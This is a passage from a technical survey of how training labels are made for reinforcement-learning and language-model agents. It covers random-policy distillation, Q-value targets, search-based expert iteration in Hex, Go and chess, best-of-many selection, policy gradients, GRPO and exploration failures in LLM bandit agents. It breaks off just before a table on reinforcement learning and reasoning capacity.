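Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, try to do exactly that. Their method, State-Action Distillation, makes a label for a navigation task as follows:

1. Pick a state at random.
2. For each possible action, return to that state, take the action and then act at random for up to *N* steps.
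3. Label the state with the action that led to the highest discounted reward. If no action led to the goal, discard the state and pick another.

A transformer then trains on these labels with DPT's loss. The method assumes that the best action before random play is also the best action before optimal play:

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\text{random}}(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

This holds in a simple grid with one goal, because a random walker that starts nearer the goal tends to reach it sooner. It can fail with two goals. Chen and Paternain put a reward of 1 at the left end of a row of five cells and a reward of 0.9 at the right end. With a discount factor of 0.8, the two sides of the equation agree everywhere. With 0.97, they disagree in the two rightmost cells, where an optimal agent walks left to the larger reward but the label is to go right.

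The assumption also fails for the battery. With *p* = 0.8 and two periods left at level 1, charging is optimal, but a random policy wastes the extra energy half the time. If random play follows, working is worth 0.112 and charging 0.070, so the label would be "work".

Even where the assumption holds, random play is noisy. Chen and Paternain call the number of tries or steps needed for a reliable label the trust horizon. For a bandit whose rewards lie between −*B* and *B*, the best arm comes out on top with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the learner tries each arm at least

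$$N\ \ge\ \frac{8B^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\delta}$$

times, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best means. With two arms, *B* = 1, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 2,900 tries of each.

For an MDP, let $\kappa$ be the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions before random play. The horizon must satisfy

$$N>\log_\gamma\frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)}{2B}-1$$

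so that rewards beyond it can't reverse the order. If $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa=0.01$ and *B* = 1, the horizon must exceed 71 steps. With 100 steps, the accompanying bound then requires about 32 million random episodes per action for 95% confidence. The algorithm runs one. Chen and Paternain describe the bound as conservative, and their experiments depend on the filter in step 3 instead. In a 7 × 7 Darkroom, labels became less accurate as *N* grew, because the method kept more states that were far from the goal. A small *N* gave accurate labels but only for states near the goal. The best compromise was seven steps.

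Over five tasks, State-Action Distillation came within 19% of DPT with optimal labels when it worked from a fixed record, and within 12% when it collected its own data. But in Miniworld it achieved only about half of DPT's performance. When both methods started from random play, it outperformed advantage weighting by 149% in the smaller Darkroom with a fixed record, and by 42% when the models collected their own data. This comparison is uneven, though, because advantage weighting used only the recorded actions, while State-Action Distillation tried every action from chosen states.

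This pipeline replaces the optimal or trained policy with a simulator that can restart from any state. A hospital's records or a live website can't provide such a simulator.

### Training on values instead of actions

The remaining step is to drop action labels altogether and learn the Q-function from the records, as in the battery example. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer to minimise

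$$\Big(Q_\theta(x_t,a_t)-\big[r_t+\max_{a'}Q_\theta(x_{t+1},a')\big]\Big)^2$$

where $x_t$ is the history up to the current state. The term in square brackets, the Q-target, is the observed reward plus the model's own estimate of the best it could do next. The recorded action says only which value to update, not what the model should do. At test time, the model takes the action with the highest estimated value.

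Lin and colleagues compared this with imitating the recorded actions on ten-armed bandits with a shared linear structure. Some records came from random play and the rest from LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses the structure. The table gives regret over 200 rounds, averaged over five training runs.

| Share of LinUCB records | Q-targets | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 25% | 33.9 | 173.8 |
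| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 75% | 36.4 | 78.3 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The first row involves no oracle, but its Q-target model beats the model that imitated LinUCB alone. If anything, Q-targets did slightly worse as the share of good play rose, probably because good play includes fewer tries of the bad arms. The imitator here copies whatever action is in the record, so the experiment doesn't compare Q-targets with optimal labels.

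They also tested whether the maximum in the target matters by replacing the target in Darkroom with the reward that the record went on to collect. In the two battery records, that target would be 0.293 for both first moves, so the model would not learn to prefer charging. The change lowered the average reward from 14.5 to 9.3 with random data and from 18.3 to 13.8 with expert data. These averages come from 300 episodes, and their margins of error don't account for differences between training runs.

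### Preferences instead of rewards

Some tasks have no reward to record. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces rewards with comparisons, either between two actions in the same state or between two whole trajectories. The model receives no rewards in training or in use.

Their first method puts the comparisons in the prompt but still trains on an oracle's optimal actions, with the same loss as DPT. The researchers present it as a check on whether comparisons contain enough information to identify a task. They then develop methods that learn from the comparisons alone, and report that on bandits, navigation and robot control these perform about as well as models trained with full rewards.

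Training on comparisons instead of optimal-action labels may still require an oracle to produce the comparisons. In these experiments, a program generates them from a hidden reward function. Nearly every step in Darkroom earns no reward, so a useful comparison of two moves has to reflect their long-term value. If the program computes that value from the optimal advantage function, the task must already have been solved. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this problem because it requires only their total rewards, but one comparison covering 100 steps doesn't identify which steps were good.

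Comparisons retain information about how much better one option is than another, which optimal-action labels lose. The researchers generate comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better option wins with a probability that depends on the margin. If the comparison used optimal advantages without rescaling, charging at level 1 would beat working only 51.2% of the time. The data would show that the choice is close, but it would take over 7,000 comparisons to establish which action is better.

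### Actions nobody tried

Values learned from fixed data can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data. In record B of the battery example, the battery reaches level 0 with three periods left, and the next action is to charge. Neither record contains the alternative, working at level 0, which earns nothing immediately and at most 0.091 afterwards. A network still assigns this action a value. If that value is 0.4, the maximum in Bellman's equation selects it, and the estimated value of working in the first period becomes 0.511. This exceeds the 0.404 for charging, so the policy now starts with the wrong action. An agent that could interact with the battery would try this policy, earn less than estimated and correct the error, but fixed data provide no such correction.

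The errors can lead to bad choices even when they are small on average. Lin and colleagues tested this on bandits where each task's records covered only seven of the ten arms. The model's estimates for the three untried arms were almost right on average, but taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. In 20.6% of tasks, the model chose an untried arm that was worse than the best one in the data. Without the measures they use to stabilise the Q-target, the figure was 25.9%.

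The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimate for any action with little evidence behind it. The lower confidence bound rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, where UCB would add a bonus. Suppose job A has paid 600 times in 1,000 tries and job C has paid four times in five. The rule scores A at 0.57 and C at 0.35, so it picks A, although C has the higher average.

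Pessimism doesn't always help. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the values of actions absent from the record, harmful choices stayed at about 21%. They suggest the penalty also discourages choosing good untried arms whose value the model could infer from the others. Lee and colleagues found that the lower confidence bound rule did worse than DPT on bandit records with randomly generated choices. When experts had supplied many of the choices, the rule did well, and a DPT trained on such records behaved like it. Distrusting rarely chosen arms makes sense there, because experts choosing an arm often is evidence that it is good.

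No remedy can replace missing coverage. The guarantee that Lin and colleagues prove requires the data to include, with some positive probability, every history and action that an optimal policy would produce. If the rarest history and action in the data have a probability of $1/L$, the main statistical term in the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{L}\,T^2\,n^{-1/4}$$

for $n$ records of length $T$. Halving it takes 16 times as many records. And $L$ can be enormous, because it counts whole histories. With five actions chosen at random for ten steps, each sequence of actions has a probability of about one in ten million, which makes $\sqrt L$ at least 3,000. The experiments do much better than this because a network can treat similar histories alike.

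### When rewards beat imitation

Whether value learning is worth these risks depends on the task as well as the data. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that offline reinforcement learning can beat imitation even on expert data, for example when rewards are sparse or when only a few states require a precise choice. They also showed that, on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can beat imitating an expert.

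Building on this work, Lin and colleagues give a criterion based on how much an action costs:

$$\nu(x,a)=\max_{a'}Q^*(x,a')-Q^*(x,a)$$

Copying the recorded actions does little harm if nearly all of them have a small $\nu$. Value learning can improve on copying when the records often contain serious mistakes but also cover the better actions. Applying this criterion exactly requires $Q^*$, so in practice it is a guide to judgement.

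The later results mostly fit this pattern. In the bandit table, learning from random data beats imitating a good algorithm. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of transformer, all trained only on LinUCB records, Q-targets had a much smaller advantage of 2 to 11 points of regret. The main exception was a task in which the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door. Q-targets performed poorly there with expert data, which the researchers attribute to extremely sparse rewards. Sparse rewards can therefore favour either method, because they leave few decisions that matter but also provide little information for estimating values.

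On two standard robot benchmarks, simulated kitchen tasks and a maze, Q-targets had higher average scores than imitation, including success rates of 36% versus 27% in the maze. These averages are weak evidence because they leave out every checkpoint at which the policy scored zero, and the training runs varied widely.

Language models add the problem of repetition. When Lin and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter model choose each token by its learned Q-value, it often repeated the same tokens. They returned to a policy trained by imitation and used the learned values only to adjust it. On grade-school mathematics problems, this improved accuracy over imitation alone by an average of 1.81% across mixtures of correct and incorrect solutions.

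## Making better labels by search and selection

A learner with fixed records can't test its estimates. A trainer who can simulate or score new attempts can, and can also produce labels that are better than the model's own choices without an optimal solver. The procedure is a loop:

1. The current model acts, which supplies states or complete attempts.
2. A slower process improves on the model's choices, either by searching ahead from each state or by sampling many attempts and keeping the best.
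3. The model trains on the improved choices by ordinary imitation.
4. The loop starts again with the new model.

The earlier battery example shows why the labels improve from round to round. The original policy wasted its last period, and one round of cost-to-go labels wasn't enough because they were calculated as if that waste would continue. If the improved model finishes the trials instead, the new label for the first period is "charge", and the second round reaches the optimum.

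If the values are exact, no round can make the policy worse, for the same reason that a model trained on exact cost-to-go labels does at least as well as its oracle. The policy stops improving only when no action in any state is better than the one it already chooses, and it then satisfies Bellman's equation and is optimal. This guarantee fails in large problems, because the values are estimates and nobody can search from every state.

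### A search that uses its own student

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the loop expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 10,000 simulated games from the current position. Each simulation follows the moves that look most promising so far, adds a new position to the tree and plays random moves to the end. The search then updates the average result of each move along the way. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

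At first the search used no neural network. The researchers trained a network to imitate it, using DAgger to add training positions that the network itself reached. The network eventually played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games, so imitating the same search for longer would have improved it little.

They then put the network inside the search. The score for choosing a move during a simulation became

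$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}+100\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the total reward of the simulations that tried move $a$, $n(s,a)$ is their number, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $\hat\pi$ is the network's policy. The first two terms are a form of UCB. The third directs early simulations to moves the network favours and then fades. For a move with a network probability of 0.5, it is 50 before the first try and 0.05 after a thousand, so the search can overrule the network.

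The search with the network beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but this hardly matters, because a plain search with twice as many simulations wins only 56% of games against the original plain search. The stronger search can then label new positions for training the next network.

The search's strength limits how good the next network can become, but that limit rises with every round. Anthony and colleagues found that later networks, playing without any search, easily beat search programs from earlier in training. Their final program, which started with only the rules, won 75.3% of its games against the former champion program MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

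The form of the labels also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict the move the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of simulations each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was stronger by 50 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its simulations between them, so training on the shares penalises a network less for preferring the other good move than for preferring a bad one.

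### Go with and without human games

Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first trained by imitating thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage and began with random play. Its developers independently arrived at the same loop as Anthony and colleagues.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability $p_a$ for every move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The search uses $v$ in place of random play to the end. After a game, the network trains to minimise

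$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gave to the move. The second term is the same cross-entropy loss as in imitation, with the search as the oracle.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained on it. To test this, they compared the self-taught AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network was better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

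A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same algorithm but also human games and hand-designed features, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The comparison between two networks of the same design is better evidence that the source of the labels mattered.

AlphaGo Zero's network remained much weaker on its own than with the search that trained it. The 40-day version had a rating of 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, slightly below the first published AlphaGo. A model that must act without searching therefore doesn't gain the full strength of the search it learned from. The 2,130-point difference also suggests that search could still improve on the network's moves when training ended.

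### Why the improvement can stop

Noisy value estimates produce wrong labels. Suppose a trainer simulates each first action for the battery at level 1 and labels the state with the action that earned more. If the last move is optimal, one simulation per action gives the correct label, "charge", 64% of the time, and ten per action give it 99% of the time. Learned value estimates reduce the number of simulations, but learning them takes a lot of data. Anthony and colleagues found that a value network needed more than 100,000 independent games to avoid severe overfitting. Generating that many games with the search program was impractical, so they estimated values from games between copies of the faster network. These values described a weaker player, but they still improved the search substantially.

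A search may also miss a better action. Suppose the only reward follows ten correct actions in a row, with five choices at each step. Random play succeeds about once in ten million attempts, so a search that runs 10,000 random simulations would find the reward only about once in a thousand searches. In the rest, every action looks equally bad and the labels contain no useful information.

The network can cause such failures by giving a good move almost no probability. The search may then never try the move, so the next labels will again give it no support. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search might try any move. A new version of the program also took over generating training games only after it had defeated the current one. Anthony and colleagues used neither safeguard, although their search always tried every available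 first move at least once.

### A strong teacher that stays the same

In chess, by contrast, a very strong search program already exists. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish 16 to label the positions in ten million human games. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A transformer learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching.

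| Player | Rating in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer's rating stayed 412 points below its teacher's, which corresponds to scoring about 9% against the teacher. In fast online games, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Those games included some help from its teacher. Every forced win had the same label of 100%, however many moves it took, so the model could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When its best five moves all looked like near-certain wins, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, used Stockfish's choice among the five.

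The last row of the table shows that the labels could have been better. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the two versions of Stockfish spend roughly the same time on it. Dividing that time equally among the moves provides a value for each but lowers playing strength by 224 points.

Labels for every move were still useful. A smaller model trained on the values of all moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 65.7% when it was trained to copy Stockfish's best move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the number of labels, since each position provides only one best move but a value for every move.

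They think the method is unlikely to produce a model much better than its oracle, and they consider this a safety advantage because training is unlikely to introduce substantial unknown capabilities. A better oracle has to come from outside the training process. For example, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a similar model with the newer Stockfish 17 as its oracle.

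Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero's approach, produces its own labels through self-play and search. Without search, its value network was rated 2418 in the same tournament, above the transformer's 2299. The two differ in more than the source of their labels. Leela's networks also take the history of the game as input, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on a later Leela design, describes its aim as playing strength rather than distilling a search algorithm. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a recent Leela transformer, plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone.

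### The same plans from shorter searches

When the teacher already finds optimal plans, selection can't improve them, but it can reduce the search needed to find them. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Beyond A\** on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. Their first model learned to write out the search steps of A\* followed by the optimal plan. A\* broke ties at random, so the model learned to produce different searches for the same puzzle.

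The researchers then sampled 32 answers to each training puzzle. They replaced the original A\* record with the shortest answer if that answer was shorter than the record and ended in an optimal plan. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting data and repeated the process twice. They tested the final model, Searchformer, on 200 new puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles solved optimally | Length of A\* search relative to the model's |
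|---|---|---|
| Imitates A\* | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| After round 1 | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| After round 2 | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| After round 3 | 93.7% | 1.34 |

By the third round, Searchformer's searches took 26.8% fewer steps than A\*'s on the puzzles it solved optimally. The share of puzzles it solved optimally hardly changed after the first round and stayed below the 100% that A\* guarantees. Each step takes a transformer far more computation than it takes A\*, so a shorter search isn't necessarily faster. The selection also depended on an optimal solver. Lehnert and colleagues had an A\* solution to every training puzzle and used optimality to decide which answers to keep.

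### Keeping the best of many schedules

Optimal solutions to many scheduling problems take too much computation to find, but comparing two solutions is easy. In the job shop problem, each job must pass through a set of machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. *Self-Labeling the Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Corsini, Porrello and colleagues, 2024) trained a network that builds a schedule by repeatedly choosing which job to advance. For each training problem, the network sampled 256 schedules, and the shortest became the label for the next update, so no solver was needed.

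The next table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known schedules on a standard set of 80 test problems. The last column covers the largest problems, which have 100 jobs and 20 machines, while the training problems had at most 20 of each.

| Method | All problems | Largest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: the job with most work remaining goes first | 19.5% | 8.3% |
| Model, one schedule | 13.4% | 5.8% |
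| Model, best of 512 schedules | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Integer-programming solver, one hour | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Constraint solver, one hour | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The constraint solver was much better overall, so a trainer who can run it for an hour per problem would still get better labels from it for most problem sizes. On the largest problems, the model found better schedules than either solver.

Training on the best of several samples works only while the samples differ. If the lengths of a model's schedules roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of 256 is about 2.8 standard deviations shorter than the average. Training on it improves the model's typical schedule but can also make the schedules more alike. If the standard deviation halves, so does the improvement available from the next selection. If all 256 schedules are identical, the label is the model's usual answer, and training stops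 improving the model even if a much better schedule exists.

A batch of 256 sampled schedules has a 92% chance of including one as good as the model's best 1%, compared with 28% for a batch of 32. But Corsini and colleagues found that larger batches improved the trained model only slightly, most clearly on problem sizes it had not trained on. Larger batches also need more memory, and the method discards all but one of the schedules.

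### Choosing attempts by regret

Unlike a schedule's length, which is exact, a bandit's reward depends partly on luck, so an attempt that chose poor arms may still collect the most reward. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, therefore rank attempts by regret. In each round of their method, Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, the language model makes several attempts at every training task, writing out its reasoning before each choice. They keep the attempts with the lowest regret, fine-tune the model on the full text of those attempts, and repeat the process with the new model.

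Computing regret requires the arms' true mean rewards, which the trainer knows because the trainer generates the tasks. The model doesn't receive these means in training or in use. The best arm's expected total is the same for every attempt at a given task, so ranking attempts by regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward, and the trainer doesn't need to know which arm is best. For a live website or a patient, the true means are unknown, and the trainer would have to estimate them.

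The method doesn't need an expert algorithm such as UCB. Because it uses only supervised fine-tuning, Park and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. They trained the model on short stories about decisions, such as a company choosing how to price its software, and drew the rewards separately from the text.

The results were clearest on tasks that reveal the rewards of all the options after every round, so the model does not need to explore. With Gemma 2 9B, average regret over 50 rounds (training used only 25) fell from 28.5 to 12.1 for one kind of reward and from 18.0 to 13.3 for another, but it barely changed for a third (20.6 to 20.5).

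The evidence is weaker in ordinary bandits, where the model receives only the reward for the action it chose. The table gives the highest regret in any test run. The p-value comes from a test of whether training changed the distribution of regret.

| Model | Rounds | Before | After | UCB | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 194.8 | 172.4 | 41.4 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 228.4 | 186.7 | 55.4 | 0.28 |
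| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 173.1 | 143.9 | 226.6 | 0.089 |

All three worst cases improved, but a single worst run is a noisy measure, and none of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. UCB also had an advantage because it received the rewards as numbers rather than as text. When the arms' means changed over time, GPT-4o mini's worst regret fell in all three test settings. Park and colleagues also report that the model found the best arm more reliably near the end, but their figures show an improvement in only one of the three settings, no change in another and a slight decline in the last.

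Using true means removes the luck in the rewards, but an attempt can still score well because the model guessed correctly. In the earlier two-door example, the correct door gives 1 and looking first reduces the reward to 0.9. A model that looks half the time and otherwise opens a door at random earns 0.7 on average. If the trainer samples eight attempts at each game and keeps the best, the kept attempt is a lucky guess in 90% of games, because a lucky guess beats every attempt that looked first. A model that copies the kept attempts therefore looks only 10% of the time and earns 0.54 on average. Regret gives the same ranking, because a lucky guess has a regret of zero and looking has a regret of 0.1.

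With enough attempts, selection therefore produces the same labels as a privileged oracle. Park and colleagues analyse this limit in a simplified setting that reveals all rewards, and prove that a one-layer attention model trained on the best choices in hindsight learns a standard low-regret algorithm. Training on these labels loses nothing in that setting, because the model never has to give up reward to get information. Bandits are an intermediate case, because each try of an arm provides both a reward and evidence.

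A trainer could avoid the problem by averaging each strategy's results over both positions of the prize before choosing a strategy. Looking would then average 0.9, against 0.5 for the alternative. With a language model, the trainer would first have to work out which of the model's free-form attempts follow the same strategy.

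## Reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts

In policy-gradient methods, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely depending on the score. Nobody has to know the best action at any step. Training the model to copy only its best attempts, by contrast, uses the reward to select the training texts but not in the update itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correctness, passed software tests, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores among the possible rewards.

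For an attempt with total reward $R$, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H_t)\Big]$$

where the baseline $b$ is usually the average reward of recent attempts. The sum is the same quantity that imitation uses, but with the model's own actions in place of the oracle's. After a better-than-average attempt, the model imitates itself. After a worse one, it moves away from what it did.

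In principle, this lets the model do better than its labels would allow. The imitation loss is lowest when the model matches its oracle, whereas expected reward is highest at the best policy the network can represent. In the earlier two-door game, neither imitating a privileged oracle nor training on only the best attempts taught the model to look first. The policy gradient favours looking first because it includes the unlucky guesses as well as the lucky ones.

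### One update by hand

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B always pays 1. The model chooses B with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is its only adjustable number. The model starts at $p=0.1$, so $x=-2.20$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $x$ is $1-p=0.9$ for choosing B and $-p=-0.1$ for choosing A.

In ten attempts, the model picks A nine times and B once, for an average reward of 0.55. The average gradient is

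$$\frac1{10}\Big[9\times(0.5-0.55)\times(-0.1)+(1-0.55)\times0.9\Big]=0.045$$

With a step size of 10, $x$ rises to −1.75 and the probability of choosing B rises from 10% to 15%. The single try of B accounts for nine-tenths of the update.

In 35% of batches, however, all ten attempts choose A. Every reward then equals the average, so the model doesn't change. Without a baseline, the reward of 0.5 for each choice of A would lower the probability of B to 6%. Over many batches the updates still favour B, but their expected size is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If B started at one in 10,000, the expected update would be 900 times smaller, and nearly all batches would contain no B at all. An oracle avoids this problem because it labels the good action whether or not the model would have tried it.

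Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several attempts at each task and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out what happens when every attempt fails: all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no signal. The tasks a model most needs to learn are often the ones that teach it nothing.

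### Greedy agents

Language models tend to make this problem worse because they settle early on an action that has done fairly well. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this with Gemma 2 models on bandits lasting 50 rounds. With ten arms, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten rounds. When they answered without written reasoning, they tried about 25% of the arms.

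The smallest model also had a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action earned low rewards. In a test that varied the number of repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model.

The largest model had a different weakness. When asked to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result, it calculated the right arm in 87% of rounds. Yet in 64% of those rounds, it took the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. Under the paper's definitions, that choice differs from UCB's only when UCB would pick an untried arm. The gap between knowing and doing is therefore a failure to try new arms, even after the model has worked out that it should.

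Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and actions. Regret fell for both. The smaller model's coverage of the arms first dropped but was 12% higher after 30,000 updates. When the prompt contained at most ten repetitions of an action, the smaller model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still favored that action when there were many repetitions. The trained models still explored less well than UCB.

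Some of the missing exploration could be added by hand. A bonus of 1 for each untried arm during training raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Trying every arm once at the start also helped a lot, and according to an earlier version of the paper by Schmied and colleagues, it almost closed the gap between the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and UCB. The model could use evidence well once it was made to collect it. Both remedies rely on the designer knowing that every arm is worth trying, which is reasonable with ten arms but not with the millions of possible actions on a computer.

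Training on expert demonstrations worked better than training on reward on these bandits. Supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 episodes played by UCB brought the small model's regret to about UCB's level, with or without written reasoning in the examples. *When Greedy Wins* also found that a teacher's signals train a model better than the raw bandit reward. A 3-billion-parameter model failed to learn a good strategy from the raw reward. UCB takes almost no computation, so there is little reason not to use it on a bandit.

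Reward is more useful when no such expert is available. In noughts and crosses, where a loss scores −1, a draw 0 and a win 1, reinforcement learning raised the small model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Its average against a strong tree-search program rose from −0.95 to 0, which means the model had learned to draw. The model needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to do well.

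The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and 50 rounds are too few for a fair test with 20 arms. In that setting, the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB only because UCB was still exploring when the episode ended.

### What exploration corrects in planning

Bandit problems test whether a model explores, but not what it learns about how actions combine. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a graph, where a plan is a path from a starting node to a target. In the blocks world, each node is an arrangement of blocks and each edge is a legal move.

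They assume that the model's next step depends only on the target and the current node, which roughly matched the attention patterns of their small transformers. Let $N(g,s,k)$ be the number of times the training paths with target $g$ go from node $s$ to node $k$. After supervised training, the optimal model predicts

$$P(k\mid g,s)=\frac{N(g,s,k)}{\sum_{k'}N(g,s,k')}$$

If no path to $g$ in the data passes through $s$, any prediction at $s$ for target $g$ fits the data equally well. Suppose the data contain the path A → B → C for target C and the path C → D for target D. A planner would join them to get from A to D. The model has no examples of being at A with target D, so the loss does not favour moving to B. The model has memorised which nodes occur together but has not learned which nodes can be reached from which.

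Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, with no baseline, the policy-gradient loss is identical to the supervised loss on the correct paths the model has just generated. The advantage of reinforcement learning here therefore comes entirely from new data. If the model happens to pass through A on its way to D from some other starting point, the successful path supplies the missing example. In their experiments, further supervised training on the original paths reduced accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while policy-gradient training improved it.

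The same process gradually removes alternatives. Suppose two next steps are both correct and equally likely. Whichever one the model samples earns a reward and becomes more likely, so the model is more likely to sample it again. With a step size of 1, a single success moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 62–38. The average push is zero, so nothing restores the balance, and chance eventually leaves the model with one option. The researchers prove that, once the model has stopped making errors, its expected distance from an even choice among the correct steps never shrinks. Their trained model ended up writing a single path for each pair of nodes in 100 samples, and accuracy on new pairs fell as the variety disappeared. (Subtracting the average reward would stop the drift where every attempt succeeds, but variety can be lost before then.)

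A common remedy is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model. The stable probabilities are then either zero or proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(k\mid g,s)\,e^{v(k)/\lambda}$$

where $v(k)$ is the chance that a path through $k$ succeeds. This keeps alternatives that the original model liked, but it can also keep bad habits. If the only good step starts with a probability of 1% and every other step fails, $\lambda=0.5$ raises the good step to just 7%, whereas $\lambda=0.1$ raises it to 99.6%.

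In theory, Q-learning avoids the collapse because it estimates how good each step is instead of reinforcing whichever one the model took. But rewarding only complete correct paths isn't enough. In the researchers' analysis, all steps towards a given target then get the same value, except the final step to the target itself, and in the experiment accuracy fell to almost zero. They fixed this with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for each illegal move. A legal step from which the target is reachable then gets a value of 1, a step with only one of these properties gets 0, and a step with neither gets −1. Because all good steps have the same value, the model keeps its alternatives. It can also learn from paths that another policy generated. It was clearly more accurate on new pairs than the policy-gradient model.

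These benefits depend on a checker that detects illegal moves, though it doesn't have to identify the best move. The proof also requires training to keep trying every combination of target, node and next step. This is feasible with 100 nodes and a one-layer transformer, but it is impossible to try every text a language model could write. Because every workable step has the same value, the method doesn't favour short plans.

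### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model learns only from successes it can already produce, reinforcement learning might just make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Given $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

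Average accuracy (pass@1) can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. If training raises its success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows the percentage of held-out mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved during training with GRPO.

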